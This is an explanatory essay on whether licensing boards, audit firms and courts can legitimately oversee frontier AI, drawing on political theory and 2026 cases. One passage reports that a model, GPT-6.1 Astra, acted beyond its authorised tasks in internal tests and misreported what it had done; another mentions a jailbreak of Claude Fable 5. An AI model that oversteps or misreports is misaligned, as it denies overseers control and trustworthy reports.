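# The legitimacy of licensing boards, audit firms and courts as overseers of advanced AI

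## What third-party overseers do, and what legitimacy means

A third-party oversight body is an organisation that permits, checks or judges what an AI developer does, and is separate from both the developer and the public its system affects. The main kinds are licensing boards, audit firms and courts. Other industries have long had all three. Regulators license medicines, accountants audit company books, and judges hear cases brought by people whom a product has harmed. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Oversight bodies for these models are new, and their powers are patchy. Much of the debate about them concerns those powers, and the rest concerns their legitimacy, which roughly means whether people have good reason to accept the bodies' decisions and whether they in fact do.

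### A release decision in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer, to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched only days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, and the government's letter contained no specific account of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It also said that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together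 spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a method that broke them broadly.

That account comes from an interested party, and the government gave less detail. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the workaround. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed technically.

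With a licensing board, Anthropic would have applied before the launch, the board would have judged the evidence on safeguards against a standard fixed in advance, and the model would have stayed off the market until the board approved it. The Commerce order was a little like licensing. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), drawing on an analysis by a Washington think tank, says that the directive made foreign access conditional on an export licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. But the department imposed this condition after customers had started using the model and, if Anthropic is right about the letter, without giving specifics that the company could answer.

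An audit firm could have become involved at almost any point, if Anthropic or a statute had allowed it. After 12 June, its obvious job would have been to reproduce the jailbreak, try the same task on rival models and record the result, since that was the fact in dispute. It could not have blocked the launch or restored access. Its report would have had an effect only if others acted on it, for example if a regulator changed an order or a hospital declined to buy.

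A court can act only after somebody sues. If Anthropic or a customer had challenged the order, a judge could have paused it, struck it down or let it stand. The judge would mainly have considered whether the department had the power it claimed and had used it properly, and would have considered the safety of Fable 5 only as far as the law made it relevant. A separate dispute that spring shows how courts can respond. In March the Defence Secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in two courts. News Anyway reports that an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label, while another federal judge granted a preliminary injunction suspending it. The suits differed in scope, so the two rulings do not necessarily conflict. Courts can also order the release of documents. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*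 (Allen, 2026) describes a suit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the unpublished framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

### Authorising and checking

An overseer that authorises gives permission that a developer must have before deploying a model, while one that only checks can examine, report on or sanction the developer's conduct but cannot withhold permission. The two differ in who is affected when the overseer does not act, or acts slowly. If its authorisation is required, the model stays off the market, and the developer and its customers have to wait. If it only checks, the model can run in the meantime, and the people it might harm bear the risk.

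An injunction can halt a deployment altogether, but it is still a check, because developers don't need a court's permission to launch. The European Union's AI Office also has checking powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

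Some proposals could involve either authorising or checking, depending on the details. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, with a regulator able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Such a regulator authorises releases if the company must wait for its answer, and checks them if the company may go ahead unless the regulator objects. If legislators don't specify which, they leave most of what matters about the scheme undecided.

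### Rule-maker, intermediary, company and public

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual picture of regulation, in which one party makes a rule and another obeys it or doesn't. In its regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model, the regulator adopts a rule to change the target's behaviour, and the intermediary is anyone who acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to bring about that change. A regulator may want an intermediary because the intermediary has staff in the field, easier access to the target, more knowledge of the subject, or independence. It may also want one for its legitimacy, since an audience will sometimes accept a verdict from an intermediary that it would not accept from the regulator.

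Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal say in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* that intermediaries draw on their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy. This treats legitimacy as something an intermediary already has. If so, a legislature cannot make a new AI auditor legitimate just by giving it powers such as a right of entry to a developer's offices.

California's recent legislation fits the model fairly well. The state sets standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. These organisations do the assessing, and the developer is the target. In other cases the roles overlap. A licensing board that writes its own standards is both regulator and intermediary, and a court that has to interpret a broad statutory phrase partly makes the rules. The target can also write rules. Martino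 Lena points out that AI safety involves taking positions on what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when testing may stop, and that developers still take many of these positions by their own criteria.

The model also broadens the idea of capture, which ordinarily means that an oversight body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Abbott and Levi-Faur use the word whenever one party in the system dominates another. Either a company or a regulator may dominate an auditor. A regulator may, for instance, set up an intermediary to create the illusion of action. An AI auditor therefore has to stay independent of both the company it audits and the regulator.

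The public is the fourth party, and the one whose acceptance is at issue. The RIT model includes "beneficiaries", the people a rule protects, who may sit on an intermediary's board or act as monitors. In the case of AI, the public is a wider group that includes both the people a misused model could hurt and the customers who lost Fable 5 for eighteen days. The people at risk are likely to complain that an overseer was lax, and the customers that it overreached. No decision about Fable 5 was likely to please both groups, so their acceptance has to rest on something other than liking the result.

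### Legitimacy, legal authority, trust and effectiveness

Legal authority is the power that a constitution, statute or contract gives a body. Sociological legitimacy is the public's belief that the body has the right to decide, whether or not that belief is justified. Normative legitimacy is a moral right to make decisions that others should respect.

The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that every system of authority depends on a belief among those who obey, which can come from long tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. A new AI board has no tradition and probably no charismatic leader, so it would have to rely almost entirely on trust in legality.

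Philosophers disagree about what normative legitimacy requires. John Locke thought it depended on consent, while John Rawls asked what could justify the use of coercive power. Under Joseph Raz's test, which suits expert bodies well, an authority is justified if the people under it would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. Hardly any buyer of an AI model can tell whether its safeguards are sound. If a board can, a hospital that relies on the board's verdict will protect its patients better than one that guesses. But Raz's test makes authority depend on the board continuing to judge better than its subjects do, so a board that falls behind the technology fails the test even if its statute hasn't changed.

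Legal authority, sociological legitimacy and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other two. A board with a statutory power to license models would have only legal authority if the public knew that a minister had given its seats to developers in return for donations. A private company that sold a popular "safe AI" seal to anyone who paid, without testing anything and without a legal mandate, would have only sociological legitimacy, as long as shoppers believed it was entitled to say which products are safe. Normative legitimacy is the hardest to find alone. One candidate is a panel of competent, unpaid testers with open procedures, to whose verdicts the developers have publicly promised to defer. No contract or statute binds anyone, and the public has never heard of the panel. On Raz's test, and arguably on Locke's, the developers ought to respect its decisions. A critic could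 reply, with some force, that developers cannot consent on behalf of the people their models endanger.

Belief and justification are harder to separate than these examples suggest. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that belief alone does not make power legitimate. What counts, he argued, is whether the other things people believe would support a good case for that power. On this view, a survey that found high approval of the paid-for seal would be weak evidence of its legitimacy, since the same shoppers presumably believe that a safety seal should involve a test. Bernard Williams added that a state that provides security still owes its people a justification of how it does so. By that standard, even if the Commerce Department was right about the jailbreak, it owed the people it cut off a fuller explanation than they got.

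Trusting an auditor means expecting it to be honest and competent, which is different from accepting its authority. People can trust a university laboratory without thinking it has the right to forbid anything, and they can accept a court's right to decide a case while expecting it to decide badly. Wanting oversight is also different from accepting a particular overseer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites a Carnegie Endowment survey from the spring of 2026 in which roughly three out of four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. That is strong support for testing, but it doesn't show which body they would let do it.

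Finally, effectiveness is whether a body prevents the harm it exists to prevent. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to act beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform and sometimes misreported what it had done. The decision may well have been effective. But OpenAI's own people set the standard and judged that the model had not met it, and if they had judged otherwise, outsiders would have had no say. Results still count, and the next set of distinctions includes them.

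### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected, above all through elections, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problem. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* defines as the quality of the process in between, judged by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. These are primarily standards for normative legitimacy, though Schmidt also uses them to explain what the public will and won't accept.

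Suppose an audit firm spends a month checking whether a new model's safeguards stop it from helping people break into hospital networks. The firm reports that the safeguards are adequate, and the developer releases the model the next day.

Judging input legitimacy requires knowing who decided what "adequate" means. An elected legislature may have written the standard after hearing from hospitals and patients, or the developer and the auditor may have agreed on it in a contract. Voters cannot remove an audit firm, so its input legitimacy is always indirect. Scharpf found a similar shortage of input legitimacy in the European Union, whose voters do not directly elect a government, and concluded that its claim to legitimacy had to rest chiefly on output.

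Throughput covers how the auditors did the month of work, including whether they tested the version that customers would get and whether the developer could edit the draft. Schmidt distinguishes transparency from accountability. Publishing the report makes the audit firm transparent, but the firm is accountable only if a particular forum, such as a legislative committee, can question it about what it did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. A report softened for that reason would have a throughput defect even if every sentence in it were true.

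Output means whether the safeguards hold, and evidence of that comes late and is hard to interpret. A year without a break-in may mean that the auditors were right, or that attackers targeted other models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. On the day a model is released, outsiders can therefore judge its overseers only on input and throughput.

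Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good results and broad participation can each make up for weakness in the other. Good process, which she calls throughput, can't make up for weakness in either, but it is still indispensable because a corrupt or biased process damages legitimacy as a whole. If a leaked email showed that the developer had struck a paragraph from the hospital report, readers would doubt the finding even if it was correct. A spotless procedure, however, would do little for the firm's standing after a wave of break-ins. Schmidt reasons from theory and European cases and does not measure the effect, so it is a plausible guess that the public would judge an audit firm the way it judges the EU.

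### The question, and the situation in late 2026

What does a body need in law, in moral justification and in public belief before it can authorise or check the deployment of advanced AI? Does it keep what it needs when capability changes quickly? The second question is harder because the three can be lost at different times. Legal authority lasts until it is repealed. On Raz's account, moral justification lapses once the overseer's judgement is no longer better than that of those it oversees. Public belief may lag behind both, so that people still accept a board that can no longer do its work, or reject one that has recently become able to.

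At the end of 2026, no American overseer has a general power to license frontier models. The federal approach relies on voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while bills that would require independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations are pending in Congress and several states impose their own duties (Tam, *United States*). California has gone furthest on evaluators, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to matter well beyond the state. A group of experts there is also considering whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. In Europe, the AI Office has had its checking powers only since August. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately asked for stricter rules and pointed to models that their companies had voluntarily held back (Grande, 2026,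 *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

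## Theories of institutions that stand between citizens and power

Long before AI, political theorists asked why people should accept decisions from a body that is neither their government nor their own creation. Their answers conflict, so one theorist would accept a body because ordinary people belong to it, while another would reject the same body because it depends on those people's approval.

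### Associations and their members

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that monarchy differs from despotism, though one person rules in both, because a monarch governs through "intermediate powers", above all the nobility, which can slow or resist a royal order. The nobles were unelected and made up a small share of the king's subjects, but they were useful because they had a standing of their own.

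Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the United States in the 1830s, thought that democracy had removed a check on power when it removed the aristocracy. He argued that citizens, who were weak on their own, had to rebuild that check by forming associations. He saw the courts as a similar check, and called their power to strike down statutes a strong barrier against "the tyranny of political assemblies". Émile Durkheim looked to occupational groups instead. In the preface he added to *The Division of Labour in Society* in 1902, he argued that the state was too remote from working life to regulate it in detail, but that people in the same trade could develop rules they would feel bound by.

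In *To empower people*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Berger and Neuhaus (1977) called such bodies "mediating structures". These are the family, the church, the neighbourhood and the voluntary association, which stand between a person's private life and the large institutions of public life. Berger and Neuhaus argued that people get their values from these structures, so a state that becomes detached from them loses its moral basis. They concluded that government should protect the structures and, where it can, work through them. Montesquieu's nobles were meant to resist the king, but as Philanthropy Daily notes, Berger and Neuhaus did not present the state and the associations as rivals.

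An audit firm has clients but no members, so even an honest and competent one has no claim to the kind of legitimacy that Tocqueville or Berger and Neuhaus had in mind. Suppose a firm has forty staff and three frontier developers as clients. A nurse whose hospital uses one of the developers' models cannot join the firm, vote for its partners or resign from it in protest. Schambra (1996), in *To Be Citizens Again*, a talk for the essay's twentieth anniversary, warned against a nation of "resentful taxpayers, arrogant service providers, and passive clients", and the nurse is not even a client of the firm.

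Durkheim's and Montesquieu's theories might each offer an audit firm some support. If AI auditors formed a profession that could expel anyone who softened a report, each firm could share in the profession's standing, much as Durkheim hoped. But the members would still be auditors, and they might be slow to punish a habit that most of them shared. On Montesquieu's account, the firm needs no members, only a position that neither the developer nor the government can easily take away. A firm with many sources of income and a legal right of access might have such a position, but a firm that depends on a contract its client can cancel does not.

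A membership body could also do the overseeing. An association of hospitals could commission its own tests, and its members would have some reason to accept the results because they could replace the people in charge. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, proposes "user councils" alongside oversight boards, watchdogs and academic laboratories, as a counterweight to both companies and states. But somebody has to decide which associations get a role. Berger and Neuhaus claimed that their proposals were apolitical, a claim that Gouin-Hart (2014) examines at length in *Can Policy Analysis Remain above the Fray of Politics?*. That claim would be hard to sustain with AI, since choosing between a patients' group, a trade union and a software lobby is political.

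The comparison fails, first, because many of the people a frontier model could hurt belong to no relevant association, and some live in countries where the developer has no office. It also fails because a group can give its members a sense of belonging without being good. Philanthropy Daily describes a conversation in the circle around the mediating structures project in which people recalled the profound sense of community their youth gangs had given them.

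### The neutral third party

Martin Shapiro's *Courts* (1981) starts from a situation that he thought nearly universal, in which two people cannot settle a quarrel and ask a third to decide it. This triad is appealing because both parties have agreed to the judge. Nardi (2010), in *Book Review*, recounts Shapiro's example of the "big man" in tribal societies, who obtained each party's consent directly. Once the judge finds for one side, however, the loser sees two people against him. He may still accept the verdict because he chose the judge himself.

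Stone Sweet's *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* separates consensual dispute resolution, as when villagers take a quarrel to a shaman, from compulsory resolution, in which one party can start a case against the other's will. Large societies cannot let every litigant choose the judge and the rule, so in compulsory cases, on Shapiro's account, law and office replace consent. The only consent left is the founding act that set up the court, and judges therefore depend on looking impartial. But they also enforce the government's law, which creates a conflict when the government is a party. Shapiro did not think judges could ever fully escape this conflict.

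Meta's Oversight Board is somewhere between the two types. It rules on disputes over what people may post on Meta's platforms, and its decisions in individual cases bind the company. According to Just Security, Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only funder, though the board now recruits for itself. Meta consented to this judge, but a user whose post it removed did not, and if she loses, she has lost to both the company and a body the company funds. Meta has promised to comply when it loses, and it did comply after the board overturned its removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. A founding member insists that the board's independence is real, and cases like that one support the claim, but an insider's word will not settle the matter for a user who has lost.

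When a developer hires an AI auditor, the public is in a worse position than that user. The developer and the auditor have already agreed on terms when the public first encounters them, through the published report. Shapiro's reasoning suggests that people will believe such reports when they criticise the developer and discount them when they clear it. A licensing board has the opposite problem if the government that appoints it also buys AI for its own agencies. A developer that is refused a licence while a rival with a large government contract gets one will suspect that the board was on the rival's side.

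The triad does not fit pre-release testing very well, because it requires two parties who each argue a case. A board that reviews a new model usually hears only from the developer, and the people at risk are not yet known. The board could appoint an advocate to argue against release. This would give the people at risk a hearing, although none of them would have chosen the advocate.

In a later essay on why some courts succeed in striking down laws, Shapiro (2019) complained that explaining their success by their legitimacy was "too tautological to be satisfying". He also described a common view that courts build up goodwill by making popular decisions and rely on it when they occasionally make an unpopular one. If that is right, the order of an AI board's decisions matters. A new board has no goodwill to rely on, so it takes a much larger risk if its first big decision is to block a popular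 model than if it does so in its tenth year.

### Delegation as a credible commitment

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who wrote mainly about the European Union, defended unelected regulators that have no members. His argument starts from the premise that politicians cannot be relied on to keep certain promises. Suppose a government announces that it will keep unsafe models off the market. A year later an election is close, the country's leading developer is ready to launch, and a waiver would please investors and customers. The developer could foresee this when the rule was new, so it never took the rule very seriously. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the moment comes.

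Suppose that adequate safeguards would cost an AI developer $300 million and exclusion from the market would cost it $1 billion. If the developer cares only about money, it will build the safeguards only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 30 per cent. If a minister can grant waivers, the developer may put that chance at 20 per cent, however strict the statute is. If the minister hands the decision to a board whose members no politician can dismiss, the estimate may rise to 80 per cent, even if the safety standard stays the same.

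Majone saw independence as the purpose of delegation. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), he distinguished an agent from a trustee. Politicians appoint an agent to save themselves work, and want the agent to decide as they would. They appoint a trustee to restrict their own choices, which works only if the trustee is free to disagree with them.

Companies struggle to keep promises too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Just Security reports that the company all but removed this commitment in February 2026, and that its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Whether or not that was a good reason, the company was free to act on it. An outside board would have taken that choice away from Anthropic. If the board had also covered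 competitors, it would have removed much of the reason for the change.

Majone thought that unelected regulators could earn legitimacy by achieving a narrow goal set in statute and following demanding procedures, such as giving reasons and submitting to court review. He limited the argument to policies that can make everyone better off. He believed elected majorities should make decisions that take from one group to benefit another.

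The democratic objection to AI licensing is that it involves choosing between competing interests, and voters have little control over the people who choose. A strict standard costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue than a big one. Delaying a medical model protects the people its errors would harm, but withholds it from patients it would have helped. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, observe that delegation can stretch until the influence of the popular will is "so attenuated as to be merely nominal". For an AI board, the chain might run from voters to a legislature, the board, a testing contractor and finally the contractor's software.

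Majone could reply that the legislature sets the goal and can abolish the board. That answer is stronger for a central bank, whose inflation target anyone can check against prices, than for a board told to keep AI "safe", which makes policy every time it decides what the word means. The board will also have to change its tests as models improve, and each change gives politicians and developers a chance to argue that the standard was never fixed. A legislature could reduce this problem by fixing the goal and the procedure for revising tests, while leaving the tests themselves to the board.

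### Moral tests of a right to rule

Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), has three parts. The first is the test of whether people do better by following an authority than by relying on themselves. The second is that an authority should base its directives on its subjects' reasons, and the third is that a directive should then replace those reasons when the subjects decide what to do. If a board forbids hospitals to let a model write prescriptions, a hospital should not weigh the order against its own favourable impression of the model, because the board has already taken such evidence into account and the hospital would be counting it twice.

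On this view a board can have authority over some people and not others. It may have authority over the hospital but not over a university laboratory that understands the model better. It can also have authority over the developer, even though the developer's engineers know more about the model than the board does, because people judge badly from bias as well as ignorance. A company in a race to launch has a strong incentive to underrate the danger to strangers. If obeying the board would help the company act on its reason not to endanger them, the board has authority over it. The board still has to know enough for its mistakes to do less damage than the developer's bias.

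Critics usually object that Raz does not ask who appointed the authority, so a self-appointed panel of brilliant engineers might count as legitimate. He did allow that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. How much risk a country accepts from AI may be one of those matters.

Buchanan and Keohane require less agreement about what is right. They consider an institution legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and penalizing people for breaking them, and if the people subject to it have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. They deliberately set this standard lower than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only just institutions, few institutions would get enough support to work, and progress towards justice needs working institutions.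 Buchanan and Keohane therefore think the right response to a legitimate but flawed institution is to reform it.

Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises the standard in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* and summarises it as continuing consent by democratic states, certain substantive criteria, and conditions concerning knowledge. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a democratic public, so there is a precedent for applying it in a new setting.

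Imagine that a democratic country has had a Model Licensing Board for two years. Developers need its licence before they release a large model there, and the legislature must renew the board's mandate every four years. The board promises to decide within ninety days and to apply the same tests to every developer. It has reviewed twenty models, licensing twelve on first review, sending six back for stronger safeguards and refusing two.

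The renewal votes satisfy the requirement of consent, which Buchanan and Keohane treat as presumptively necessary but never sufficient. They also require minimal moral acceptability, meaning that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. The board would fail this test if it kept licensing a model that it knew stalkers were using to find their victims. Putting translators out of work is different, because Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or giving an institution a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The legislature never asked this board to protect jobs, so the board meets the standard of minimal moral acceptability.

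Comparative benefit depends on what the country could have had instead of the board. Suppose a voluntary testing scheme in a neighboring country found the same faults in five of the six returned models within two weeks, and the developers fixed them. The board then added only one repaired model and two refusals, and it delayed twelve sound models by up to ninety days. The delay was probably worth it if one of the refused models could have shut down hospital networks, but not if both refusals were over missing paperwork.

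The board fails the criterion of institutional integrity, which requires it to do what it says it does. Its files show that it skipped the break-in test for three models, all from the country's largest developer. One skipped test might be an oversight, but three for the same company look like favouritism, and the board had promised equal treatment.

Accountability affects how well anyone can tell whether an institution meets the other criteria. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance, which requires information. If the board publishes only a list of licences, outsiders cannot discover the skipped tests or compare the board with the neighbouring scheme. Buchanan and Keohane also worry that democratic states neglect foreigners. The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 singled out foreign nationals, who cannot punish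 the officials responsible by voting. The imagined board would need some way for users abroad to complain.

There is no formula for combining these results, and Buchanan and Keohane say they are not offering timeless necessary and sufficient conditions. On the most natural reading, the board has a real but weakened claim to support, which it will lose if the favouritism continues. Until then, a developer that is refused a licence has some reason to comply even if it thinks the refusal was wrong.

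The standard may still be too lenient for a national licensing board. Buchanan and Keohane set it for institutions that have no worldwide electorate to answer to and seldom wield coercive power. A licensing board can keep a product off the market, and it operates in a country with elections, so citizens can reasonably demand more democratic control of it than of the World Trade Organization.

### Audit as ritual

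Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, questioned an assumption shared by the theorists discussed so far, that an overseer can do its job. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else without much evidence that it worked, though it did provide comfort. When an organisation is too complicated to inspect, auditors tend to check its control systems instead. They look at whether a procedure exists, whether somebody has signed it and whether the file is complete.

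Michael Power described two ways auditing goes wrong. An organisation may set up a compliance office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which he called decoupling. Or it may reorganise its real work around whatever the auditors can count, which he called colonisation. Scandals do not necessarily discredit auditing, because people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

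In AI, the equivalent would be an auditor who starts by asking whether a model will help someone break into a hospital network, finds this difficult to establish, and ends up confirming that the developer has a risk policy. The public might still be reassured. Even an accurate check can be useless if nobody acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a trial of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The system flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up.

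A model is easier to test than a hospital, though. An auditor can try the same attack on the same version a thousand times and count how often it works, which is not a ritual. Power's scepticism applies better to the parts of an audit that can't be tested this way, such as the quality of a developer's internal security or its promises about models it has not built yet.

### When AI weakens the overseers

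In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI damages the institutions that might control it, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations such as courts and hospitals put into practice. An institution gets its legitimacy from people who follow those norms every day, argue about them and slowly adapt them. It lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence.

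Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways AI damages institutions. Staff who pass their work to AI lose their skills, and their juniors no longer learn by taking over from them. Automated decisions hide the rule behind them, so the people affected cannot contest it and staff cannot see when it needs to change. People who spend their days with agreeable software get less practice at disagreeing with colleagues. In one of their examples, a tax authority bills someone for $100,000 on the basis of an AI system's output and cannot explain how the system reached the figure. They regard the bill as illegitimate because nobody can account for it or tell whether a similar taxpayer would get the same one.

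An AI overseer with too few testers will be tempted to let one model grade another. Hartzog and Silbey mention Elsa, an AI system used in part of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which has reportedly made up studies. Even an accurate tool would cause trouble, because AI moves judgement to the people who design the system, a point Hartzog and Silbey credit in a footnote to the legal scholar Ari Waldman. If a board bought its grading tool from a frontier developer, some of the board's judgements would come from a company it was supposed to judge.

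In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, not as they work in practice. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI help and no help. Similarly, a board that uses AI to screen every model may do better than one whose five experts have time to screen only a tenth of them.

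The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing the exchange for Jotwell in April 2026, thought this somewhat beside the point, since Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions work as well as what they produce. He has doubts about causes, because trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were declining before AI arrived. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a burning house. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but wanted "Generative" in its title, because the argument concerns current approaches and not every possible kind of AI.

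"Death sentence" overstates the evidence. One of the studies behind the claim about lost skills, for example, is a survey in which knowledge workers reported their own mental effort. Perlman's objection does not defeat the narrower claim that an overseer that cannot explain its decisions gives people less reason to obey them, whatever the alternative was. Hartzog and Silbey quote a remedy from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify the system's work, and leave AI out wherever it would harm a bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such safeguards would last under pressure to save time and money. An AI board could at least write them into its rules and let outsiders check that it follows them.

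Bullock and colleagues worry about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect the state behind the overseer. They define AGI as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They use Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups could use it to organise so effectively that the state loses its authority.

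A licensing board borrows its authority from the state. If people came to depend on a developer for payroll, medical appointments and legal advice, they might see an order to suspend the developer's model as an attack on themselves and side with the company. A board with access to a developer's systems could also become a way for the government to look at the developer's users, so it would need firm limits on what it may collect and pass on.

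All this is conjecture. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully anticipate AGI's effect on liberal institutions, and they note that democracies adapted to industrialisation, partly through social security and formal collective bargaining. The Fable 5 order showed that the American state could control a frontier developer in June 2026. But the order tested legal authority, and we can't infer from Anthropic's compliance whose side its customers were on.

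### What each account requires

No overseer could meet every requirement in the table below. For example, a board whose members can vote out its leaders will find it harder to keep an unpopular promise than a board with protected seats.

| Account | Source of legitimacy | What an AI overseer would need | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate powers and associations (Montesquieu, Tocqueville, Durkheim, mediating structures) | Independent standing, or the participation of members | Members who can remove its leaders, or a position that neither state nor developer can take away | Many people at risk belong to no relevant association |
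| Neutral third party (Shapiro) | Consent to the judge, later replaced by law and office | No dependence on either side, and a hearing for both | Pre-release testing often has no opposing party |
| Credible commitment (Majone) | Keeping a promise that politicians would be tempted to break | Protected tenure, a narrow goal, published reasons and court review | "Safe" is vaguer than an inflation target, and the tests must keep changing |
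| Service conception (Raz) | Helping people act better on their own reasons | Judgement that does less damage than the ignorance or bias it replaces | The test leaves out who appointed the overseer |
| Minimum standard for a right to rule (Buchanan and Keohane) | Consent, decent conduct, comparative benefit, integrity and accountability | Equal treatment, results better than the alternatives, and records that outsiders can check | The standard was meant for bodies without an electorate |
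| Audit as ritual (Power) | Comfort, which may be unearned | Direct tests of the model, and someone obliged to act on the findings | Auditors can test models more directly than they can test hospitals |
| Erosion by AI (Hartzog and Silbey) | People who practise, question and adapt shared norms | Staff who can do the work themselves and explain each decision | The overseer without AI may be worse |
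| Weakened or overbearing state (Bullock, Hammond and Krier) | A balance of power between state and society | Enough public support to suspend a popular system, and limits on surveillance | The argument concerns future systems |

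## How governments pass authority to outside verifiers

A government that wants outsiders to assess AI models usually delegates authority in steps. The legislature tells an agency to designate verifiers, who then examine developers. Voters elect the legislators and, in an American state, the governor who directs the agency. Voters' control over an assessment therefore depends on what authority each body delegates and whether it can revoke it.

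### Proposals for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed in *Regulatory Markets* that governments decide what results they want from AI companies and let private regulators work out how to get them. Both had ties to companies that such a scheme would regulate. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was then affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

A private regulator would apply for a licence by showing that its methods achieve the required result. The result might be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor its customers and penalise violations. The government would set rules for competition between the regulators.

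Hadfield and Clark wanted to fix two weaknesses. Legislators, officials and judges don't know enough about AI to write detailed rules for it. Industry standards bodies have the knowledge, but they are unelected, and many of the decisions concern values, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation. In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide those questions and private specialists would do the technical work. Competition would also give the specialists a reason to invest in new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark thought the public sector was unlikely to build such tools.

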